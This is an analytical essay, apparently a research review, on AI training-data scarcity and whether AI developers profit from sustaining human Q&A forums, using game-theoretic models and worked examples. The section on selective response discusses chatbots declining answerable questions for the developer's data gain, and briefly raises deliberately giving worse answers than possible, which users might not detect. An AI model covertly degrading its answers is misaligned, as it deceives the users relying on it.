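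Published training runs use less data than that projection. The trend implies nearly 60 trillion tokens for 2026, while Reflection AI's Beam used 23.8 trillion. Yet Reflection was already repeating its English web text, partly because it didn't have enough. A developer with strict quality standards can run short of suitable pages long before it has used the whole web.

The scarcity of human text may not give developers a reason to protect the web. Villalobos and colleagues put the growth of public text at between 0 and 10% a year, while the datasets were growing by 140%, so even a healthy web could not have kept up. Developers that want ever more tokens need other sources whether or not the forums survive, and they can also use those sources to replace the text lost when a forum dies.

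### What can replace new human text

The cheapest substitute is an archived crawl. Crawls from before ChatGPT's release contain hardly any chatbot text, and they supply knowledge that does not go out of date, though they don't cover anything that happened later. Developers can train on them more than once, but the benefit soon fades. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic data powering pretraining*, says that repetition begins to hurt the model after about four passes, or about two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

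Filtering makes newer crawls usable. A developer can reject a bad page without knowing who wrote it, and Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which discarding half of an already deduplicated web dataset produced the best model. Fluent machine text is harder to remove, because detectors miss much of it once someone has edited it. *ForTIFAI* (2025) avoids the need for detection by giving less weight in training to text that the model predicts with high confidence, since models tend to write such text. Models trained this way could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The method helps a model learn from the unusual human posts in a crawl, but it doesn't make up for human posts that were never written.

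Synthetic text can replace a surprising amount of web text by volume. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens, generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Much of it consists of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with 600 million parameters trained only on this dataset scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Both of those models had extra training in answering questions, but they were weak baselines, since neither did better than chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The synthetic model also came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model of similar size trained on far more text.

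So a developer can generate text in the question-and-answer form that makes forums convenient to train on, but it still needs a source for the facts. The PleIAs model did much worse than Qwen on tests of broad web knowledge, and some of the facts in its training text came indirectly from the web, through the models that generated that text. PleIAs also had to add a small set of documents on topics such as recent events and AI research newer than its copy of Wikipedia.

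Reinforcement learning can produce answers that nobody has written down. The developer gives the model a problem whose solution a computer can check, such as repairing a program that fails its tests. The model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that pass. lvwerra, in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, calls generated data checked this way a cornerstone of the later training stages. For code and mathematics, it replaces much of what Stack Overflow supplied, including the votes, since a passed test is better evidence than an upvote. This method is far less useful for advice on grief or on choosing a school, where no program can check the answer. It also requires a supply of problems, and willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, points out that many of these were also on the public web and that developers are fast running out of hard ones.

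Paid experts can supply knowledge that models lack and that tests can't check. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the annual revenue of Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with specialists, at $450 million. But experts cannot match the web's volume. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would need a year to write 70 trillion words, roughly the scale of Common Crawl, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. It is also hard to know what to ask experts for, since someone hired to write about a database does not know which fault its users will run into next month.

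The users do know, and many of them now tell a chatbot. A transcript can contain the question, the error message, the first fix that failed, and sometimes confirmation that the second one worked. Shumailov and colleagues expected such records of people's interactions with AI models to become more valuable as machine-generated text spread. But the answers in a transcript come from the model itself, so unless the user reports back, training on them is close to the loop that causes collapse. Users can also refuse to let the developer train on their conversations, and a developer with few users has few conversations to use.

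Other private text is plentiful but hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens. This text is probably lower in quality than web text, using it raises serious privacy objections, and it belongs to several companies that have no reason to pool it. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

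Because developers have so many partial substitutes, a general data shortage is unlikely to halt AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reaches that conclusion after a deliberate search for bottlenecks, though it expects them to slow progress. The harder question for stewardship is whether particular kinds of knowledge will go missing.

### Which new facts still need human writers

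The usual examples of knowledge that only fresh human writing can supply are new events, new software and personal experience. For events, a little new writing is enough. No model can work out who won an election from older text, but a few pages can supply the result, and newsrooms, courts and statistics offices will publish those pages whatever happens to forums. A chatbot can also retrieve a report when someone asks. The developer therefore needs access to only a handful of good sources for most events, and forums matter mainly for those too small or too local for anyone to report.

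New software used to be the best example of this loss, but AI agents have made it a weaker one. An agent can install a new release, read the code and documentation, run it and record what fails, so it can learn much of what programmers once had to tell each other. But it can't recreate every user's mixture of old hardware, outdated libraries and private data, which causes many of the stranger faults. Users now describe those faults in private chats, which only the chatbot's developer can see.

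Personal experience is the strongest of the three. Only patients can report what living with a drug is like after two years. A model will write a plausible report based on older ones, but repeated sampling loses rare cases such as unusual reactions. Tests can't verify these reports, and a few hired specialists can't reproduce the experiences of thousands of patients. People tell chatbots about such experiences, but health conversations are among the most sensitive data a developer could train on.

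People seem least inclined to abandon sites where they share experience, if the earlier finding that Reddit saw no decline comparable to Stack Overflow's still holds. The greater threat to these sites is contamination by machine-written text. A false report of a side effect may read just like a true one, and members of r/changemyview did not spot the invented experiences posted there. A developer may therefore gain more from keeping machine-written text off these sites than from sending them visitors.

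### What one more year is worth

A developer keeps its old web text whether or not the web stays human, so helping to keep the web human affects only the next year's text. That text is worth much less than web text as a whole, which is very valuable to developers. According to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, more than 60% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on Common Crawl. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* relays an analysis of small models that attributes most of the improvement in pretraining from 2019 to 2025 to data.

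The formula that Kang and colleagues fitted to their models gives an idea of the difference:

L(D) = E + B / D^β

The loss L can be modelled as L = E + B/D^β, where D is the amount of training text, E is the part of the loss that more data cannot remove, and B and β are constants that depend on the kind of text. The figures here assume that β is 0.3, which is close to common estimates. If a developer with a mix like that of Olmo 3, which is 76% web text, had to train without that text and could not replace it, the removable part of its loss, B/D^β, would rise by about 54%. One more year of web text, at the top growth rate of 10%, would lower that part by less than 3%. Discussion spaces supply only part of that year's text, so their contribution is smaller still.

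This calculation treats all tokens alike, so it undervalues new writing. A thousand posts about a fault discovered last week barely change D, but they may be the only source on that fault. A better measure is how many users' questions would go unanswered without the new posts. Nobody has published that number, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, and one question in 200 depends on information that only a programming forum would have recorded. If revenue fell in proportion, the developer would lose $50 million a year. It could lose more if programmers choose their chatbot by how well it handles the newest tools.

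Replacing the posts might cost less. Stack Overflow was receiving roughly 16,000 advanced questions a month when ChatGPT appeared, or 192,000 a year. If experts charged $100 to write up each one with a good answer, this would cost about $19 million a year, some 4% of Mercor's yearly revenue. The developer should then hire the experts rather than pay more than $19 million a year to save the forum. But it would have to know which 192,000 questions to commission. If it has a popular chatbot, it can find them in its users' conversations. Otherwise, the forum could be worth up to the full $50 million to it.

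Both figures cover a single year, but a forum that has emptied may not recover. A model lacks only the newest facts after one year without the forum, but after ten it lacks most of what has changed in the field, except what the substitutes have supplied. A developer deciding whether to let a forum decline therefore has to count the cost of later years too, which is likely to rise each year.

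## When a single developer gains by protecting a forum

An AI developer can support a forum without paying it by leaving it some questions to answer. If a chatbot declines a question about a new programming framework, the developer loses that user for the moment, but the user may ask on a forum instead, and the thread can improve the next model. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, call this policy selective response and work out when the developer gains from it. Their model has only one AI developer, so no rival can train on the resulting threads. Even in this favourable setting, the gain depends on demanding conditions.

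### The selective response model

The model follows one new topic, on which the AI starts with no data, through a number of rounds. At the start of each round the developer retrains on everything the forum has produced so far. Every user then has a question and takes it either to the AI or to the forum. The developer's only decision is x_t, the share of the questions brought to the AI in round t that the AI answers. Anyone it turns away posts on the forum. Three formulas describe what follows:

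- Data: D_{t+1} = D_t + (1 − p_t), starting from D_1 = 0
- User share: p_t = x_t / (1 + exp(β(w − a(D_t)·x_t)))
- Revenue: U = r(p_1) + γ·r(p_2) + γ²·r(p_3) + …

Here p_t is the share of all users who get an answer from the AI in round t. Everyone else adds to the data, so a round in which all users ask on the forum produces one unit of data. The function a(D) gives the AI's accuracy, which rises with the data, and w is the constant value of asking on the forum. Users compare w with a(D_t)·x_t, the AI's accuracy multiplied by how often it answers. The sensitivity β sets how closely they follow that comparison. At zero they choose at random, and at a high value nearly all of them pick the better option. The function r turns the user share into revenue, and γ is the discount factor for one round.

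Taitler and Ben-Porat's main example has 10 rounds, an accuracy of a(D) = 1 − exp(−0.3D), a forum value of 0.5, a sensitivity of 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and revenue equal to p². In round 1 the AI's accuracy is zero, so even if it answers everyone, only 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%, of users choose it. The other 99.3% ask on the forum. By round 2 their threads have raised the AI's accuracy to 26% and its share to 8%. The table compares answering everyone in every round with answering nobody for four rounds and everyone after that.

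| Round | Accuracy, always answering | User share | Accuracy, four silent rounds | User share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 26% | 8% | 26% | 0% |
| 3 | 44% | 35% | 45% | 0% |
| 4 | 54% | 59% | 59% | 0% |
| 5 | 59% | 71% | 70% | 88% |
| 7 | 65% | 82% | 72% | 90% |
| 10 | 70% | 88% | 74% | 92% |

After four silent rounds, the AI has the user share in round 5 that it would otherwise reach only in round 10. Its total discounted revenue rises about 5%, from 2.36 to 2.48, and users' total benefit rises about 8%, from 5.73 to 6.20. Users as a group lose nothing during the silent rounds, because if the AI answered everyone in those rounds, some people would accept answers worse than the forum's, and the average user would end up slightly worse off than if everyone had used the forum.

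### What happens with less patience

A developer that cares less about later revenue should be less willing to wait, and repeating the example with other discount factors shows how much less. Each figure is the change in total revenue compared with always answering. Taitler and Ben-Porat published only the result for four silent rounds at a discount factor of 0.9, and the other figures are new calculations from their formulas.

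| Discount factor per round | Two silent rounds | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.7% | +7.6% | +9.0% |
| 0.9 | +2.1% | +7.9% | +5.4% |
| 0.8 | +2.7% | +7.7% | −0.2% |
| 0.7 | +3.3% | +6.5% | −8.5% |
| 0.5 | +4.5% | −2.0% | −34% |

The more impatient a developer is, the shorter its most profitable silence. The best length is four rounds for a developer that doesn't discount the future, three for one with a discount factor between 0.7 and 0.9, and two for one with a factor of 0.5. Only extreme discounting makes silence unprofitable. Two silent rounds lose money when the factor is below about 0.22, and a single one loses money below about 0.12. A short silence gives up almost no revenue because the AI has so few users in the first two rounds.

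These factors apply to one round, so their yearly equivalents depend on how often the developer retrains. If it retrains every three months, a factor of 0.8 per round is equivalent to 0.41 per year. A developer that values next year's revenue at 80% of this year's would have a factor of about 0.95 per round, which is high enough for it to profit even with four silent rounds. Ordinary impatience is therefore not much of an obstacle in this example.

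### Why revenue has to grow faster than use

The gain depends much more on the assumption that revenue is the square of the user share. If revenue were proportional to the share, as it would be if the developer earned a fixed amount per answer, the developer would want its AI to answer as many questions as possible. In the model, every question either gets an answer from the AI or adds to the forum's data, so the number answered by the end of any round is the number asked so far minus the data. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that answering fewer questions in one round leaves more data in every later round. The AI therefore answers fewer questions in total, however long the developer waits.

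Selective response is therefore never profitable when revenue is proportional to use, even for a perfectly patient developer. Discounting makes it worse, because the lost answers come first. In the example with a factor of 0.9, proportional revenue turns the 8% gain from three silent rounds into a 5% loss, and four silent rounds lose 15%. The argument depends on the paper's technical assumption that accuracy doesn't rise too steeply with data. In one of Taitler and Ben-Porat's examples, which violates this assumption, partial silence is profitable even with proportional revenue, but the gain is only about 0.001%.

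Squared revenue changes the result because the developer earns more when its users are concentrated in fewer rounds. Two rounds with half the users bring in 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while one round with none and one with all of them bring in 0 + 1 = 1. Silence moves the AI's answers from early rounds, when its share is small, to later rounds, when its share is large. The AI gives fewer answers in total, but the higher revenue per answer can outweigh that loss.

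Taitler and Ben-Porat justify this kind of revenue curve with network effects, arguing that a large user base attracts disproportionately many partners and investors. This is plausible for a developer's total use, but their model is about a single new topic. A chatbot covers thousands of topics, so its share of the questions on any one of them barely changes total use, and over such a small change a curved revenue function is close to a straight line. Selective response makes more sense for a topic that determines which product people buy. For example, programmers adopting a new language might all subscribe to whichever coding assistant handles it best.

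### How large the gains can be

Taitler and Ben-Porat also prove that there is no limit to how many times more revenue a developer can earn from the best policy than from always answering. Their proof uses a case in which revenue stays near zero until the developer's user share passes a threshold, then rises steeply. A developer that always answers never gathers enough data to pass the threshold, while one that stays silent until the last round does. We can infer little from the theorem about the size of a likely gain.

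The equivalent result for users is that selective response can almost double their total benefit. The example behind this result has an AI that is nearly useless and users who can hardly tell it from the forum, so about half of them choose it. These users do best if the AI never answers. Their benefit then almost doubles because everyone gets the forum's better answers, and training data plays no part in the gain.

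The developer's interests and the users' can also conflict. In one five-round example, the forum is good (w = 0.7) and users are better off if the AI never answers, but the developer then earns nothing. In another, the forum is poor (w = 0.1) and the developer earns money only above a high threshold, so it stays silent for four rounds and answers in the fifth. Its revenue rises from zero to 0.89, but users lose about 4% because they have only the poor forum while the AI is silent.

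### What the model leaves out

The model has only one AI, so a user the AI turns away can only go to the forum. Taitler and Ben-Porat call this assumption unrealistic, because a real user can try a competing chatbot. The forum is also passive. It doesn't sell its threads or block crawlers, and it doesn't decide which of the AI's questions to publish, as a forum would in the exchange that *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) proposes.

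For a developer deciding whether to protect a forum today, the more important omission is that the AI in the example starts at zero and learns only from forum threads. A real developer also has documentation, agents that can test new software, and its users' conversations. Suppose instead that each question the AI answers gives the developer half as much data as a forum thread, because some users report back on what worked. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best gain from two, three or four silent rounds then drops from about 8% to under 1%. A developer whose chat transcripts are at least half as informative as forum threads therefore has very little reason to send users away.

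The model also treats the AI as "silent" whether it declines to answer, says that it lacks data, or deliberately gives a worse answer than it could. Users in the model know in advance how well they will be served, and in the example nearly all of them go straight to the forum during the silent rounds. But a real user who receives a deliberately poor answer may not recognise it as poor, and would then have no reason to ask anyone else. An open refusal with a link to a forum is closest to what the model describes.

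### Why the data may not dry up

A developer gains nothing from restraint if people keep writing useful answers anyway. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, argues that people probably will keep contributing, because the AI answers the easy questions and this makes the forum's members more willing to answer the hard ones.

Gans's argument starts from a familiar problem on forums, which is that a member who sees an unanswered question wants it answered but would rather somebody else did it. In his model, a question has a value V to users in general, and each member gets a part of this, αV, once anyone has answered. Whoever answers also gets a personal reward u, such as reputation, but bears a cost C + c, where C is the same for everyone and c varies. The forum shows the question to one member at a time, and if that member passes, the next one sees it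 a period later. Members give a weight δ to a benefit one period away.

Members answer whenever c is below some threshold ĉ. At the threshold, answering and waiting are equally good:

αV + u − (C + ĉ) = αV · δq / (1 − δ(1 − q))

The left side is the member's payoff from answering now. The right side is the value of leaving the question to others, where q is the chance that the next member answers it. Without AI, q is F(ĉ), the fraction of cases in which the cost is below the threshold.

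If an AI answers every question whose extra cost is below some level k, users try it first and post only what it can't answer. The next member answers only if the cost lies between k and the threshold, so q falls to F(ĉ) − F(k). Because somebody else is less likely to answer, waiting is worth less, and members become willing to answer somewhat harder questions. People and the AI together then cover a wider range of questions than people did alone. Gans assumes that the AI is free, instant and as good as a human on the questions it can handle, but the result still holds if it falls slightly short.

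Gans concludes that the training data expands, which is true only if it includes questions that the AI answers itself. His equation also implies that the chance of a human answer, q, is always lower with the AI than without it. When the threshold rises, the left side of the equation falls, and the right side can fall to match it only if q is smaller. For example, suppose that extra costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, αV = 1, u is 0.2 less than C, and δ = 0.9.

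| AI answers extra costs up to | Members answer up to | Chance that the next member answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.18 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 4% |
| 0.8 | – | 0% |

As the AI improves, people write fewer answers, and the ones they write address harder questions. This is much better for a developer than an even decline, but the supply still shrinks, and in the last row it stops. Gans does not see this as a problem, because the AI then covers everything people would have answered and more. In his model, however, the AI's ability is fixed and nothing goes out of date. If the AI needs new answers to keep up with new software, it will begin to fail on questions it used to handle, and users will have to wait for people to start answering again.

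### Where Gans expects trouble

Gans names several ways his result could fail. The most practical is that a forum has fixed costs. A site funded by advertising can lose so many easy questions, and the visits that came with them, that it can no longer pay for its servers and staff. It then closes, and people can no longer post the hard questions there either. AI developers might have to support such a site to keep getting its data, and this could be worthwhile for a single developer even if selective response is not.

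Members could also lose motivation. If the AI answers most questions, fewer users are left to award reputation points, and members may resent working for free for a commercial AI company. A study of the photo-sharing site Unsplash by Peukert and colleagues, cited in *Good Question!* (2026), provides some evidence of this. It found that contributors uploaded less and left more often after their pictures were included in an AI training dataset. In Gans's equation, this loss of motivation is a fall in u, which lowers the threshold directly. If u falls far enough, the AI's arrival reduces the range of questions that get answered.

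A developer could make up for lost motivation by paying for answers, but Gans shows that it will pay for too few. Let R be the revenue that one more answer brings the developer. Starting from a point where members answer nothing that the AI can't, it is efficient to get an answer whenever its extra cost is below R − C + αV. The developer finds it profitable to start paying only if the cost is below

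R − C + αV · (1 − δ)(1 + f) / (1 − δ + f),

where f measures how many members have costs close to that level. With δ = 0.9 and f = 1, the fraction is 0.18, so the developer acts as if the members' own interest in the answer were worth less than a fifth of its real value. The reason is that payment speeds up everyone. Each member can then expect somebody else to answer soon, which makes waiting more attractive, and the developer has to pay extra to overcome this.

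### What forum members have done since

The Stack Overflow data fit Gans's prediction about the mix of questions but not his optimism about the supply. The share of advanced questions rose steeply, as he would expect. But Han and colleagues also found that by late 2025, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the earlier trend. The number of advanced questions appears to have fallen too, though less steeply than the total.

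Gans's model assumes that users post every question the AI fails to answer, so it can explain a fall in advanced questions only if the AI has learned to answer them. In practice, users may give up, or keep trying in a private chat until something works. A developer can still learn from the private chat, but if the user gives up, no answer is recorded anywhere.

Gans's theory is mainly about the people who answer questions. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) followed these "producers" from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. They defined producers as users who had written at least ten posts in the first year, at least 80% of them answers. Producers initially wrote about 3.8 answers a week on average. When ChatGPT came out, their output immediately fell about 0.2 answers a week below the earlier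 trend, and it kept falling. The share of their answers that askers accepted rose by about two percentage points.

Gans's equation implies fewer but more useful answers. The same pattern would appear if producers had fewer questions to choose from and picked the ones they knew best, so the study doesn't settle whether members became more willing to take on hard problems. Producers asked about new subjects more often than other users. After the release, 3.3% of their questions carried a tag that had not existed before, compared with 1.9% for people who mainly asked questions. This suggests that experienced members are especially valuable to a developer, since they bring up the topics on which it has the least data.

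Kim and colleagues propose that AI systems send new, disputed or experience-based questions to human communities and answer well-documented ones themselves. This is close to selective response, but the developer gives up less, because the AI would often get the redirected questions wrong anyway.

Gans disagrees with Taitler and Ben-Porat in large part because their models make different assumptions about what users do after a bad answer. In Gans's model, users notice the failure and post the question, so the forum loses only what the AI can already handle. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's selective response model, anyone the AI answers contributes no data, however bad the answer. In round 5 of the example, an AI that always answers serves 71% of users with an accuracy of 59%. If accuracy means the share of good answers, 29% of all users get a bad one and never post. If everyone who got a bad answer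 posted instead, the best gain from two, three or four silent rounds would fall from about 8% to about 0.3%, because the forum would get most of the useful questions without the developer's help.

Gans also assumes that people answer because they want the answer to exist. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a different model, in which public knowledge is a by-product of people working things out for themselves. Someone who debugs a program for their own use learns something that others can use too. When an AI supplies the solution, that person makes less effort and the by-product is lost. If the AI is accurate enough, the stock of public knowledge can fall to a low level and stay there, which also makes the AI less reliable. Forums contain both kinds of writing, but a thread usually starts with someone who needs help, and AI replaces that person's effort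 most directly.

### When the forum is also a competitor

The selective response model treats the forum mainly as a supplier of training data, but the forum also competes with the AI for users, so a developer can gain from its decline. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) presents an earlier model in which the forum gets worse as people leave it, because fewer members remain to answer questions. The title refers to the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer. In the model, adding an AI system can similarly leave users worse off than if they had only the forum.

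In this model the developer decides when to retrain. Each retraining costs money, and the AI's answers become less useful with every round since the last one. Its profit in a round is

v_t = r·p_t − c_m − x_t·c_train,

where r is now the revenue from having all users, p_t the share who use the AI, c_m the running cost, and c_train the cost of training. The decision x_t is 1 if the developer retrains and 0 if it doesn't. Users choose between the AI and the forum according to how useful each was in the previous round.

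Suppose the AI is worth 3 to a user just after training and loses half its value each round after that, while the forum is worth 1 when everybody uses it and nothing when nobody does. If the developer trains only once, users start out far better off than with the forum alone, and 95% of them choose the AI in round 2. By then the AI is worth only 1.5, and by round 4 it is worth less than 0.4, but the forum has lost so many members that it is not worth much more. After six rounds the average user has gained 6.2 in total, compared with 6 from the forum alone. After seven rounds the average user has gained 6.6, compared with 7 from the forum alone, so the AI has made users worse off.

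That developer is not acting in its own interest, though. With the costs in this example, the most profitable plan over 20 rounds is to train seven times, which leaves users better off than the forum alone would. The paradox requires a case in which failing to retrain is profitable. Taitler and Ben-Porat construct one by starting all users on the AI and having them always choose whichever option was better in the previous round. The forum is then empty and worth nothing to users, so even a badly outdated AI is better. No user gains by returning to the forum alone, although all would gain by returning together. Since the developer keeps every user whatever it does, retraining would only reduce its profit. Users get less than 6 in total, however many rounds there are, while a working forum would have given them 1 in every round.

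The published proofs use training costs so high that the developer would lose money overall, but in this last case any positive cost of retraining leads to the same outcome. A more serious limitation is the assumption that nobody else offers an AI system. A rival with a newer model would take all the users, so competition protects users from this kind of neglect even if it weakens the motive to protect the forum. Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that a regulator could limit the time between trainings, which would help users but would not bring the forum's members back.

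*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reaches a milder version of the paradox without assuming that the developer neglects its model. Facts change at random, and people can either ask the AI or find out for themselves at a cost. What they write becomes training data for the next model. If the AI is very accurate, more people rely on it, fewer find things out, and its data go out of date. If it becomes inaccurate, more people find out for themselves again. Accuracy settles where both choices are equally good, which is 70% if a correct answer is worth 1 and finding out costs 0.3. People are then exactly as well off as they would be without the AI. Better model designs or larger datasets don't change this figure, because people respond to them by contributing less. A developer could raise the AI's accuracy above 70% only by changing the incentive to find out, for example by paying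 people to do so.

Whether a single developer gains by protecting a forum depends on how much it needs the forum's threads and how much it would gain by drawing away the forum's users. In the Braess model the developer has no need for the threads, since retraining restores the AI to full quality even if the forum is empty. In the selective response model the threads are the only source of data, and the forum stays equally attractive however few people use it. If the forum's quality depended on its membership in that model, the AI's four silent rounds would also make the forum a stronger competitor when the AI began to answer, which would reduce the gain from silence. But always answering could then empty the forum so early that the AI never learned the topic, which would increase the gain from silence. For a developer with plenty of transcripts, the forum is only a competitor, and the developer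 does better without it.

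## Why rival developers protect too little

The models so far include only one AI developer. When there are several, all of them can train on the threads that one developer has paid to protect, and any of them can serve the users it turns away. Taitler and Ben-Porat warn that this could lead to a "tragedy of the commons", in which every developer would benefit from new forum data but none will risk losing users to a competitor. The phrase comes from a 1968 essay by Garrett Hardin about herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so they all add animals until they ruin the pasture.

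### Why a forum is not a pasture

Hardin's argument applies to a resource that people use up, as cows use up grass, but training on a thread leaves it intact. Williams (2026) draws this distinction between land and information in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, and points out that AI companies all reuse the same public data, such as Common Crawl, while spending more and more on proprietary data.

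Crawling adds to a site's running costs. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) asks how far the organisations that host shared content are in effect subsidising AI development. Ten developers that each crawl a site cost it roughly ten times as much as one, although a shared archive avoids most of the extra cost.

The greater harm comes from displacement and contamination, which the finished products cause. If a developer stopped training on Stack Overflow, its chatbot would still draw questions away from the site, so restraint in training protects very little. A forum needs someone to pay for its upkeep, which makes it an underfunded public good. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) links the problem to earlier research on digital public goods, where people can benefit without contributing and so have a reason to leave the contributing to others (free-riding).

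The difference matters for the choice of remedy, as a comparison with fishing shows. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, studied two rivals whose catches determine how many fish there will be later. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, set out the solution. Next year's stock is whatever the two fishers leave, raised to a power α between 0 and 1, in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. With a discount factor δ, they do best together if their combined catch each year is a share 1 − δα of the stock. As rivals, each takes

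(1 − δα) / (2 − δα).

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the best combined catch is 52.5% of the stock each year, but the rivals take 69%. The stock then settles at 0.31 instead of 0.475, and they catch 14% fewer fish a year. Rivalry can even wipe out the fish. If the stock grew by a constant 8% a year without fishing, it would still grow by about 2.6% a year under joint management, but two rivals would shrink it by 2.3% a year until nothing was left.

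Amir and Nannerup also find that the overfishing disappears if both fishers commit at the start to a fixed catch for every future year. A fisher who leaves fish in the water then gets the whole benefit, because the rival's catch no longer rises with the stock. This remedy would fail for a forum, because all developers could still copy each new thread even if every one of them had published a binding plan. The developer that had paid for the thread would receive only its own share of the benefit.

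### What one of several developers will pay

Suppose that protecting a forum costs c now and brings all developers together an extra profit of B a year, starting next year. With interest rate r, the benefit is worth

B/(1 + r) + B/(1 + r)² + B/(1 + r)³ + … = B/r

today. If N equal firms share it, one of them gains by paying the whole cost only if

c < B/(Nr).

Suppose protection costs c = 1 and yields a total benefit of B = 0.4 a year, and the interest rate r is 10%. A sole developer values protection at 0.4/0.1 = 4, so it pays 1 and gains 3. If five developers share the benefit equally, each values protection at only 0.8, so none pays, although together they would gain the same 3. They are as patient as the sole developer, since the interest rate is the same in both cases.

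Even when the condition holds, each firm would rather someone else paid. With three firms, protection is worth 1.33 to each, more than it costs. But if they decide at the same time without consulting each other, and all follow the same strategy, each pays with a probability of only 13%, which leaves the forum unprotected 65% of the time. If the probability were any higher, each firm would do better to let the others pay.

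Most stewardship can also be done in larger or smaller amounts. Suppose that spending x on the forum is worth 4√x to all developers together, which matches the example when x is 1. They would gain most as a group by spending 4. Five equal firms acting separately would spend a total of 0.16, only 4% of that amount, because beyond that point another dollar brings any one of them less than a dollar.

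These figures apply to measures that cost a developer money but don't drive users away, such as paying a forum's hosting bill. A developer that declines questions, as in the selective response model, risks losing users to a competing chatbot. When a user switches, the competitor gets the customer and the transcript, and the forum still gets no new thread. The table shows the value of protection to one firm if half of the users it turns away go to a rival.

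| Number of equal developers | Value to one firm of funding the forum | Value to one firm of sending users there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

At a cost of 1, adding a second developer removes the gain from sending users away, while funding the forum can still be profitable with three developers. The comparison understates the disadvantage of sending users away, because it leaves out the risk that they stay with the rival. Competition therefore most discourages sending users away, the kind of stewardship that would most reduce displacement.

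Shared resources are also difficult to fund in practice. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* points out that many have no single owner who could accept money on behalf of the contributors. A developer can pay Stack Overflow's owner or donate to the Wikimedia Foundation, but neither payment necessarily reaches the people who write the content.

### A dominant developer

When firms are unequal, the capture share s replaces 1/N, and a firm pays for protection on its own if c < sB/r. In the example, its capture share must be above 25%. A developer with a 40% share values protection at 1.6, so it pays, and its rivals get the other 60% of the benefit without paying. If the amount spent on protection can vary, the firm with the largest capture share pays for all of it, but spends only s² of what would be best for the industry, or 16% for a share of 40%.

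A company's share of the benefit from a forum depends on its share of the chatbot users who ask about that forum's subject. A company with a modest share of all chatbot users could still have most of the programmers, and would then receive most of the benefit from a programming forum. Supporting a forum is harder for any single company to justify when users of every chatbot ask about its subject.

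A dominant developer has the strongest motive to sustain the supply of human writing, but it also has the most power to hold down what it pays writers. Dai and colleagues show that an AI company with monopsony power, meaning the power of a buyer with little competition, can profit by paying creators too little to get the socially best amount of effort from them.

### Repeated dealings

Rivals that deal with each other year after year can make cooperation conditional. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, extended the fishing model to let each fisher respond to the other's past catches. They keep to an agreed lower catch until one of them exceeds it, and after that both return to overfishing for good. With α = 0.5, this threat is enough to sustain the best joint catch if the discount factor is at least about 0.55. (That figure is a new calculation, and it corrects a sign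 error in the condition that Amir and Nannerup print.)

The same reasoning applies to contributions. Suppose five developers each pay 0.2 a year into a fund for forums. Each year the fund brings them a combined benefit worth twice what they paid in, shared equally, so each gains a net 0.2 a year. A developer that secretly stops paying gains 0.32 a year until the others notice and the fund ends. If they notice after one year, cheating is unprofitable at any yearly discount factor above 0.375. If they take five years, the factor has to exceed 0.82.

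Cooperation is therefore most realistic when competitors can verify it. They can easily check a payment into a fund, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a chatbot declines a fair share of questions or whether a firm's customers run undisclosed accounts on Reddit. A competition authority could also see an agreement to answer fewer questions as a cartel restricting output. A new company that never joined the agreement could take the users that members turned away.

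Cave found that threats can make both fishers better off, but that repeated or severe breaches limit how much cooperation is possible. If developers punish a cheater by withdrawing support from a forum for a few years, its members may leave for good, and the developers would have nothing left to cooperate over. That risk gives each developer more reason not to cheat, but it also makes the others reluctant to carry out the threat.

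### When a leader gains from its rivals' losses

The condition c < sB/r assumes that every developer is better off if the forum survives. A leading developer with large archives and transcripts from many users may not be, because losing the forum hurts its competitors more. When a firm profits by making its competitors' inputs scarcer or more expensive, economists call this raising rivals' costs.

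A formula in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* gives an idea of how unequal the damage could be. It describes a series of models, each trained partly on new human data and partly on the output of the model before. In the long run, the share of facts that the model has right is

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)).

Here φ is the share of facts that each round's new data cover, σ is how reliably facts pass from one model to the next, and u is the share of facts that change between rounds. Suppose that facts pass on perfectly (σ = 1), that 10% change each round, and that an open forum gives every developer new data on 30% of all facts each round. Every developer's model then has about 81% of the facts right. If the forum closes and the leader's transcripts still cover 20% of the facts, its model falls to 71%. A rival whose few users supply data on only 5% of the facts falls to 34%.

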